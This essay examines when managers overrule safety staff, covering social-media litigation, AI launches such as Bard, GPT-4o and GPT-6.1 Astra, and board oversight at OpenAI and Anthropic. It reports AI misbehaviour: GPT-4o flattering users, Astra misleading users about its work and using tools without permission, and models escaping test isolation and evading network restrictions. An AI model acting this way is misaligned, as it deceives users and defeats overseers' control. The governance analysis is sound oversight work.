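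An independent auditor will check compliance and report to a committee of state attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the auditor can see relevant company records and interview staff, but cannot obtain legally privileged material. If Meta's lawyers take part in a safety debate, the auditor may therefore be unable to see some of the record.

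Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts were still under way after Meta's settlement with the states, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled another Los Angeles case during jury selection on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

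### The overrulings nobody hears about

All these cases became public because an employee objected, a disaster drew investigators or somebody sued. That makes them a poor sample of what happens when managers overrule safety staff.

Suppose managers at large platforms have overruled staff 1,000 times, and 100 of those decisions turned out badly. If half of the bad decisions become public but only 1% of the sound ones do, the public will hear about 50 bad decisions and nine sound ones. About 85% of the known cases will be bad, compared with 10% of all cases. If 500 of the 1,000 decisions had turned out badly, the public would hear about 250 bad ones and five sound ones, so 98% of the known cases would be bad. Both records would look damning to a newspaper reader, even though managers made five times as many bad decisions in the second case.

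Mistaken warnings are even less visible. If staff wrongly predict that a feature will hurt people and a manager launches it anyway, the harm doesn't occur, so nobody sues. If the manager believes them and drops the feature, users never learn what they missed. An exception came in October 2020, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Twitter reversed the decision within days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called it a mistake. But the blocked party was a newspaper in the middle of a presidential campaign, and a teenager who loses an account over a joke has no comparable way to publicize the mistake.

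Some bad decisions also stay hidden. A ranking formula that makes millions of people slightly angrier produces no identifiable victim to bring a claim. Settlements can also keep executives from testifying. Claims Journal reported that a settlement with a school district in May spared Zuckerberg and Mosseri from appearing at a trial due to start in June. The states' settlement in August ended another trial before Zuckerberg testified. The known cases could therefore overstate the proportion of overrulings that go wrong and still understate how many do.

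The bias matters less for explaining a particular decision. The summary that attributed a weaker Facebook safeguard to lost sessions is good evidence about that decision, however the document reached the press. It can't show how often Facebook made the same choice. Estimating that would require a complete list of staff recommendations, with the expected effect of each on usage. The list would have to include the recommendations managers accepted and the rejected ones that turned out to be false alarms. Neither Meta nor Twitter has published such a list.

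## Do commercial motives explain overruling? The record of AI product launches

Fewer disputes have reached trial over AI products than over social media, so outsiders know about most of the AI disputes from leaks and from what the companies choose to say. Even so, five launch decisions between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Google released its Bard chatbot, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, and Meta opened AI companions to teenagers, all after people inside the company had raised doubts. OpenAI held back two other products, an erotic mode for ChatGPT and a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are probably as unrepresentative as the social media ones.

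### Google's rush to release Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had done much of the research behind such chatbots but had no comparable public product. By December its senior leaders had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal. The investigation drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents.

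That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. Products still needed 100% for child safety, but Gennai told the group there might not be time for perfection elsewhere. She said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

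One employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously hurt or killed. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post. In March members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Google soon opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

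Gennai said it wasn't solely her decision. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In either version, someone senior went against the reviewers' recommendation. But Gennai didn't mention passing on the reviewers' conclusion that Bard should wait, only the risks. If the leaders saw only a list of risks, they may not have known they were overruling the reviewers.

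The December meeting is better evidence of motive than the decision in March. Google was willing to accept a lower fairness score before Gennai's team had given its verdict on Bard, because of the pace of product releases rather than new findings on how much bias users could tolerate. Employees also said that leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in anything called an experiment, and that ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them.

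In Google's defense, it kept the child safety requirement at 100%, so its leaders weren't willing to give up every safety requirement for speed. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. If they were right, users who switched to Bard from a rival would have been slightly better off. An early release can also expose faults that testers miss. But an experiment should specify a result that would end it, and the conditions Gennai listed didn't include one.

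Many other Google products may never have received a safety recommendation that anyone could overrule. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud deals and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

### How user approval outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

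During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers to prompts and adjusts the model to write more answers like those that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and more recent data, had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

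The update then did well on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, which is a different problem from flattering well-meaning users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

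The doubts came from what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend time talking to a new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

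OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' bad feeling about an update was reason enough to hold it back when it had scored well and users liked it. OpenAI launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI should have given the users' approval much less weight than it did. It had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test measured those same ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to flatter people would likely pass.

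Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. When testers raise a doubt, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 40%. Suppose also that users approve of 90% of sound updates and 95% of faulty ones, which flatter them. A favourable user test then raises the chance of a fault from 40% to about 41%, so it doesn't offset the testers' doubt at all. At 41%, waiting is the better choice if a faulty launch is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay.

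A meeting could make the wrong decision because a product manager can show a chart of what users preferred, while a tester who says that something feels off can't say how bad the problem is or what would fix it. OpenAI's investigators may have faced a similar difficulty in June 2025.

OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, because a company earns more from a product people like, but approval is also a reasonable sign that a product is good. OpenAI mentioned no deadline, and it expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce the update in advance. It also reversed its decision quickly once it had better evidence. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. The full withdrawal began on Monday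 and took about 24 hours.

This is the company's own account of its motives, and it omits the testers' comments and the name of whoever approved the launch. By Sunday, withdrawing the update may also have been better for business. Still, an honest mistake explains the known facts with fewer assumptions than a commercial motive does. The case is also a borderline example of overruling, since the testers seem to have shared impressions rather than recommended a delay.

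OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, not to stop releases. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes make a tester's warning harder to ignore, but OpenAI didn't say that a tester could stop a launch if management disagreed.

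### Meta's AI companions for minors

In early 2024, Meta released AI chatbots designed for companionship. New Mexico's attorney general later obtained emails and messages about the chatbots through legal discovery. These documents became public in January 2026, shortly before a trial that Meta lost. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected recommendations from its safety staff.

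The messages support part of that. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18, writing that he didn't believe such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". A month later, an employee whose name the filing redacts reported that Mark Zuckerberg also thought adults shouldn't be able to use underage characters for romance.

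They disagreed more about what teenagers themselves could do. The same employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, which left it unclear whether the block would cover older ones. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March, two employees discussed work on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

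Staff wrote these messages at the time, but Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. "Mark decision" is an employee's report of what other managers said about him, and a manager might invoke the chief executive's name just to end an argument. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. That is a fair reply on those two points, but it doesn't explain the decision about parental controls.

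That decision also reveals the most about motive. If Zuckerberg's principle was choice, an off switch for parents would have given families more of it. He may have had other reasons, such as the time needed to build the controls or teenagers' privacy from their parents. But an off switch also reduces a product's use, so a company worried about usage would have been reluctant to offer one. In the messages Reuters quoted, nobody gives usage or revenue as Zuckerberg's reason. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that.

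Meta also failed to enforce the limits Zuckerberg reportedly favoured. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and in August Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the guidelines were a mistake and that it was changing its policies. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until a new version was ready.

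In August 2026, the judge in the New Mexico case addressed the chatbots in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as intended. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that some users would misuse them. Clegg's email makes Meta's surprise even harder to believe, because a senior executive had predicted much of the problem.

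The judge ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He also ordered it to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted two and a half years earlier. The order lasts five years, though that period can be paused during an appeal. The judge's findings about the chatbots concern how people would foreseeably use them, and don't establish whether Zuckerberg overruled his staff or why.

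### OpenAI's plan for erotic content

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, with a launch planned for December. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). According to The Decoder, Altman had announced the feature without telling his staff. If so, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to object had to argue against a promise the chief executive had already made in public.

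OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI about the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The council members were advisers rather than safety staff, but some employees also objected.

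In early January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy and had reportedly opposed "adult mode". Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised". The timing is a reason to look more closely, but an executive who opposes a product can also face an unrelated complaint, and the public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. Whatever the reason, her firing might have made colleagues who shared her view more cautious.

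The error rate of OpenAI's age check also supported the objectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and puts ChatGPT's underage users at 100 million a week. If all of them went through the check, about 12 million would pass as adults. Altman could defend erotica as a matter of adults' freedom only if OpenAI kept children out.

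After the council's vote, OpenAI delayed the launch but kept saying that the feature was coming. In late March, after two delays and objections from employees, advisers and investors, it put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company now wanted to wait for long-term research.

The people who raised concerns seem to have prevailed, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the chatbot. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company was trying to cut peripheral projects and had to consider its reputation. That same week it shut down its video app, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that it was also having trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic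 content. Given these problems, OpenAI might have shelved the chatbot even if its advisers had approved of it.

Commercial pressure can therefore favour caution as well as haste. OpenAI's investors had a financial interest in avoiding a scandal, and in this case they wanted the same thing as the advisory council. Whether a company launches a risky product or holds it back does not by itself show whether it acted from commercial motives or conscience.

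### A model OpenAI didn't release

The clearest case of safety testing stopping a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The company had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026) reported the cancellation for The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and described it as a rare case of a major AI developer abandoning a release over safety.

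Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

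After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Sixteen months later, deception was one of two reasons it cancelled a launch. This is decent evidence that the promise affected what the company did.

OpenAI gave something up by cancelling the launch, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But customers who leave an AI system to work alone need an accurate report of what it did, so releasing this model could have been bad for business too. Reports all summer of AI systems going rogue across the industry probably made the commercial risk look larger. The case shows that safety staff's findings can lead a company to cancel a launch, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so if the chief executive strongly wanted to go ahead.

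Meta has also held back a product that tests found didn't protect children from exploitation, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Companies leave products unreleased for many reasons, though, so an outsider can learn less from this case than from OpenAI's public explanation.

### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Evidence against launching | Time pressure | Who decided | Could the company undo it? |
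|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Bard, 2023 | Staff tests and a formal risk evaluation | High, because of ChatGPT | Gennai or a group of senior leaders | It could withdraw Bard, but not bad advice that users had followed |
| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' impressions | None that OpenAI mentioned | Not named | Yes, within about five days |
| Meta opens AI companions to minors, 2024 | Written objections from senior safety staff | Unclear | Reportedly Zuckerberg | It suspended access after about two years |
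| OpenAI shelves erotic content, 2026 | Advisers' unanimous vote, staff objections and age-check errors | A public launch date, which it missed | Altman announced it; unclear who shelved it | Yes, it can still launch later |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Test results worse than the predecessor's | A planned October launch | Unclear | Yes, it can put the improvements into later models |

Better evidence might have changed the GPT-4o decision. The testers had only an impression, whereas the researchers who examined GPT-6.1 Astra could show that it had done worse than its predecessor. But Google's reviewers had a written evaluation with a clear conclusion and were still overruled. Stronger evidence helps when managers have misunderstood a risk, but much less when they understand it and think waiting would cost too much.

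The cost of delaying a launch depends partly on what the company is already selling. Google had no public chatbot in early 2023, so every week of delay left the market to its rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, could keep offering the predecessor to GPT-6.1 Astra if it delayed the new model. Suppose two companies plan launches that pose the same danger to users, and a four-week delay would save each of them $30 million in lawsuits and lost goodwill. If the first still has an older model on sale and loses $5 million a week, the delay costs $20 million and is worthwhile. If the second has nothing to sell and loses $50 million a week, the delay costs $200 million, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will launch.

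The decision-maker's rank affects both whether staff can appeal and how good the evidence is. Once Meta's staff heard that the decision was "Mark's", they had nobody higher to turn to inside management. Zuckerberg is the most senior person accused of overruling staff in these cases, yet the filing contains only other people's accounts of his views. Requiring whoever rejects a safety recommendation to sign a short explanation would be most useful at the top of the company, where other people now tend to do the writing.

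A company can reasonably accept more risk when it can reverse a launch, but only if it is watching closely and can act fast. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would have been 500 people, and restoring the old model wouldn't have undone the harm. Meta could also switch its companions off, but teenagers had access to them for about two years before it did. Holding a product back is usually easier to reverse, because the company can release it later. The main exception is a market where the first company to arrive keeps the customers, and Google's leaders may have believed they were in one.

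The Bard launch best supports the commercial explanation. Google relaxed a standard to speed up releases, its employees described the pressure from ChatGPT, and one or more senior managers then set aside a negative evaluation. The explanation is also plausible for Meta's refusal to offer parental controls, but there it is an inference from what Zuckerberg's stated principle doesn't explain about the decision. He may sincerely have thought that his staff were too restrictive, as he seems to have thought about the cosmetic-surgery filters.

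The GPT-4o launch looks more like a mistake in weighing evidence, and taking the decision away from commercially minded executives might not have prevented it. An independent safety officer with the same charts and the same vague warning could easily have approved the update. A simpler remedy would be to let any expert tester pause a launch for a few days while someone works out what feels wrong. Such a pause would have achieved little at Google in 2023, because the reviewers had already explained what was wrong.

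## Can a board or safety committee restrain a chief executive?

Letting a tester pause a launch achieves little if the chief executive can lift the pause. Only the board of directors outranks the chief executive. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety reviews

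At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to investors. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release.

In the winter of 2022 the directors discussed three features planned for GPT-4. Altman told them that the joint panel had approved all three, according to *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of him by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

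Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. According to Hagey, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Microsoft at first disputed a similar account in The New York Times in 2024 and then confirmed it, so the skipped review is well established. The claim about the three features is less well supported, because it comes from reporting on a bitter dispute and Altman may have misunderstood what the panel had cleared.

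No safety team is known to have recommended against the features or the test, so neither episode is clearly a case of overruling. But they show how a board can lose control without being outvoted, since the directors depended on Altman to tell them what the reviewers had decided. Toner caught the error only because she asked for a document.

### Why the dismissal failed

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their votes were enough under the company's rules, because neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote.

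Over the following weekend Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees who might have sympathised with them had little basis for supporting them. By 22 November the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

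The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make the staff stay or make Microsoft keep supporting a company without them. The employees may have been right about Altman and the directors wrong. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and in March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his dismissal. It also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

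Dismissal is also far too large a penalty for most safety disputes. Suppose directors think a launch will do 5 units of harm, and that losing the chief executive and half the staff would do 100. They won't fire anyone over that launch, and the chief executive knows it. If they can instead delay the launch, and the delay would do only 1 unit of harm, their threat to delay is believable. A board that wants to influence ordinary release decisions therefore needs a power whose use would do less harm than the release.

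### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he would have been helping to advise the board on his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when it also gained the authority to delay a release.

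Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Monday the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews test results, finds that the safeguards aren't good enough and recommends a delay. On Tuesday Altman decides to launch anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the chief executive overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group is responsible for "providing recommendations", while leadership, meaning the chief executive or his designee, is responsible for "making all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. The group can't stall a decision by refusing to finish its review, because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them.

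Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions" and the board "may reverse a decision". Neither clause delays Altman's approval until a review, or requires anyone to tell the committee that he has rejected the group's advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of its recommendation, so an employee who asks could learn of the dispute on Wednesday. But the model will be released on Thursday unless the committee hears about the dispute, meets and acts before then.

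In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. To do this, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.

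Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. The committee can "require mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

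Under the April 2025 framework, Thursday's launch goes ahead if the committee stays silent. If the committee had an approval right, the launch could not go ahead until it agreed. Somebody would have to explain to the directors why they should approve it, and the directors would be much more likely to hear about the advisory group's objection.

It isn't clear that the committee has this stronger power in practice. OpenAI hasn't published the contract. The word "effective" could mean that the committee must approve each release, or only that it can block one if it chooses. Under the agreement, the right should also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the framework then in force was the one in which the board "may reverse" a decision.

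OpenAI's later documents don't settle the question. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers to the 2025 decision process. In the framework, OpenAI makes a promise that seems firmer: if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and under the 2025 process the chief executive makes the final decision on accepting risk. If Altman approved a launch, he would therefore also be deciding that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI must document why it is acceptable, which would at least leave a written reason that someone could check later.

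The company must obey a refusal from the committee but can disregard one from the advisory group, so staff need to persuade the committee.

### Has the committee said no?

OpenAI's safety committee has restrained management, at least mildly. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On other occasions the committee's requests for more information had held up a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of the company's compliance with the agreement. The group has reason to look for failures, so its finding that OpenAI complied on this point carries some weight.

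Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee asked for the two delays. That may mean the committee has real authority, or that it asked only for delays the company could easily accept. There is no public example of the committee facing a chief executive who insisted on launching, which would be a harder test. The dates and reasons for the two delays aren't public either.

If the company released a model after the committee had told it to stop, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract or replace the company's directors. The attorney general could take a breach of the agreement to San Francisco's Superior Court. These are serious threats, but a court case would begin after the model was in use, unless a judge acted within days. The attorney general also isn't entitled to hear about each dispute. OpenAI must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's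 authority, but it doesn't have to report when the committee declines to use that authority.

The committee's remit may also not cover the Tumbler Ridge problem. It covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Watching how people use a released model could count as part of deployment, but a decision about whether to report one user to the police is harder to fit under that phrase. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets "safety and security". If referrals fall outside the remit, an investigator whose advice management rejects can't appeal to the committee as a colleague worried about a new model can.

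### The same people on both boards

A committee can be legally separate from a company and still consist largely of people who run it. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. A director who had approved the company's launch schedule might later have to halt a launch.

The 2025 agreement deals with this partly through the directors' duties. On safety and security matters, the company's board may consider only the mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training in their duties to each. The restriction on what directors may consider is useful in court if an email shows them discussing the share price, but less useful against a director who sincerely believes that what is good for OpenAI's business is good for the mission. The restriction applies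 to the board and the committee, so it binds Altman as a director, but it's less clear that it binds him when he makes a launch decision as chief executive.

Directors' outside business ties can also create conflicts of interest. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may want a model released sooner, though that doesn't make either director unfit to judge its safety.

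California also required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware imposed a similar condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

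The appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's wording refers to a "current" Foundation director, which, read strictly, would have required moving someone off the company's board as well as hiring a newcomer. The overlap among the existing directors therefore remains, though the committee now has two members with no vote at the company.

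Christiano probably matters more for what he knows. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. If management told the committee that a test result was harmless, he could ask for the data and understand it. Toner's 2022 request for paperwork shows how much one such director can find out. Christiano is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations.

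Even two well-informed directors need staff to investigate for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The 2025 agreement requires the company to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about the amount. The board could use this agreement to get investigators for the committee if it lacks them.

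### When a decision can't wait for a committee

Most of what can go wrong in developing a model happens between committee meetings. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee any of this before the attack.

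These decisions mattered more than many launches, but none of them looked like a launch, and nobody has described Altman overruling a safety team to make them. A committee with a veto over releases could use it correctly every time and still miss the decision to resume a dangerous test.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any of the company's most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described full safety cases (detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) as an "aspirational north star". A safety researcher can cite that aspiration when arguing with a manager, but the manager can still go ahead without a full safety case.

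The rules announced on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* go further. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it in their ordinary work, and then OpenAI releases it to the public. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

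The review before employees get a model is probably the more valuable addition. At that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a mistake can do damage long before any public launch. But the number of reviews has changed more than who has the power to decide. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, but its approval isn't required, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

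Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about whether to publish, the advisory group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. This is the only decision the group makes, and on releases it can only advise. OpenAI evidently thinks it can give staff experts a final say.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a board or safety committee to make them. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A committee of part-time directors can't give that order in time, but it can make sure that the engineer on duty can give it without asking an executive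 first, and that nobody restarts the job until someone independent has looked at the cause.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic names a particular officer in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. The study also found that most frameworks leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. It measured what companies had written down in 2025, so a high score is evidence of a clearer promise but not necessarily of safer conduct.

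Under the version of the policy in force in 2025, staff sent their assessment of a model to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Together, the two would "make the ultimate determination" about whether the model had crossed a danger threshold and decide questions about deployment. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer was also responsible for approving training and deployment decisions.

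If Anthropic's safety staff said no and Amodei said yes, the officer's answer would matter most. The policy required both Amodei and the officer to make the determination, and it had no rule for breaking a tie. An officer who refused to agree could probably delay a launch until the board stepped in, which is more than OpenAI's advisory group can do. If the officer sided with Amodei, the staff would be overruled, although the board and the trust would hear about the decision in advance. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in 2024. Kaplan has the standing to oppose Amodei, but he is also a long-standing colleague with a large stake in the company.

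Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the 2026 text provides for outside parties to evaluate its models "as appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when that is. Even if the revised policy still requires a joint decision, the company wrote that rule for itself. In 2025 the chief executive and the officer could propose changes to the policy, but only the board could approve them, after consulting the trust.

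The trust is the more unusual part of the structure. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and are barred from directly holding Anthropic shares. They don't review models or approve launches. If they thought Amodei was ignoring his safety staff, they could choose different directors, who could then overrule or dismiss him. This route is slower than the one through OpenAI's committee, and dismissal by the board failed at OpenAI in 2023.

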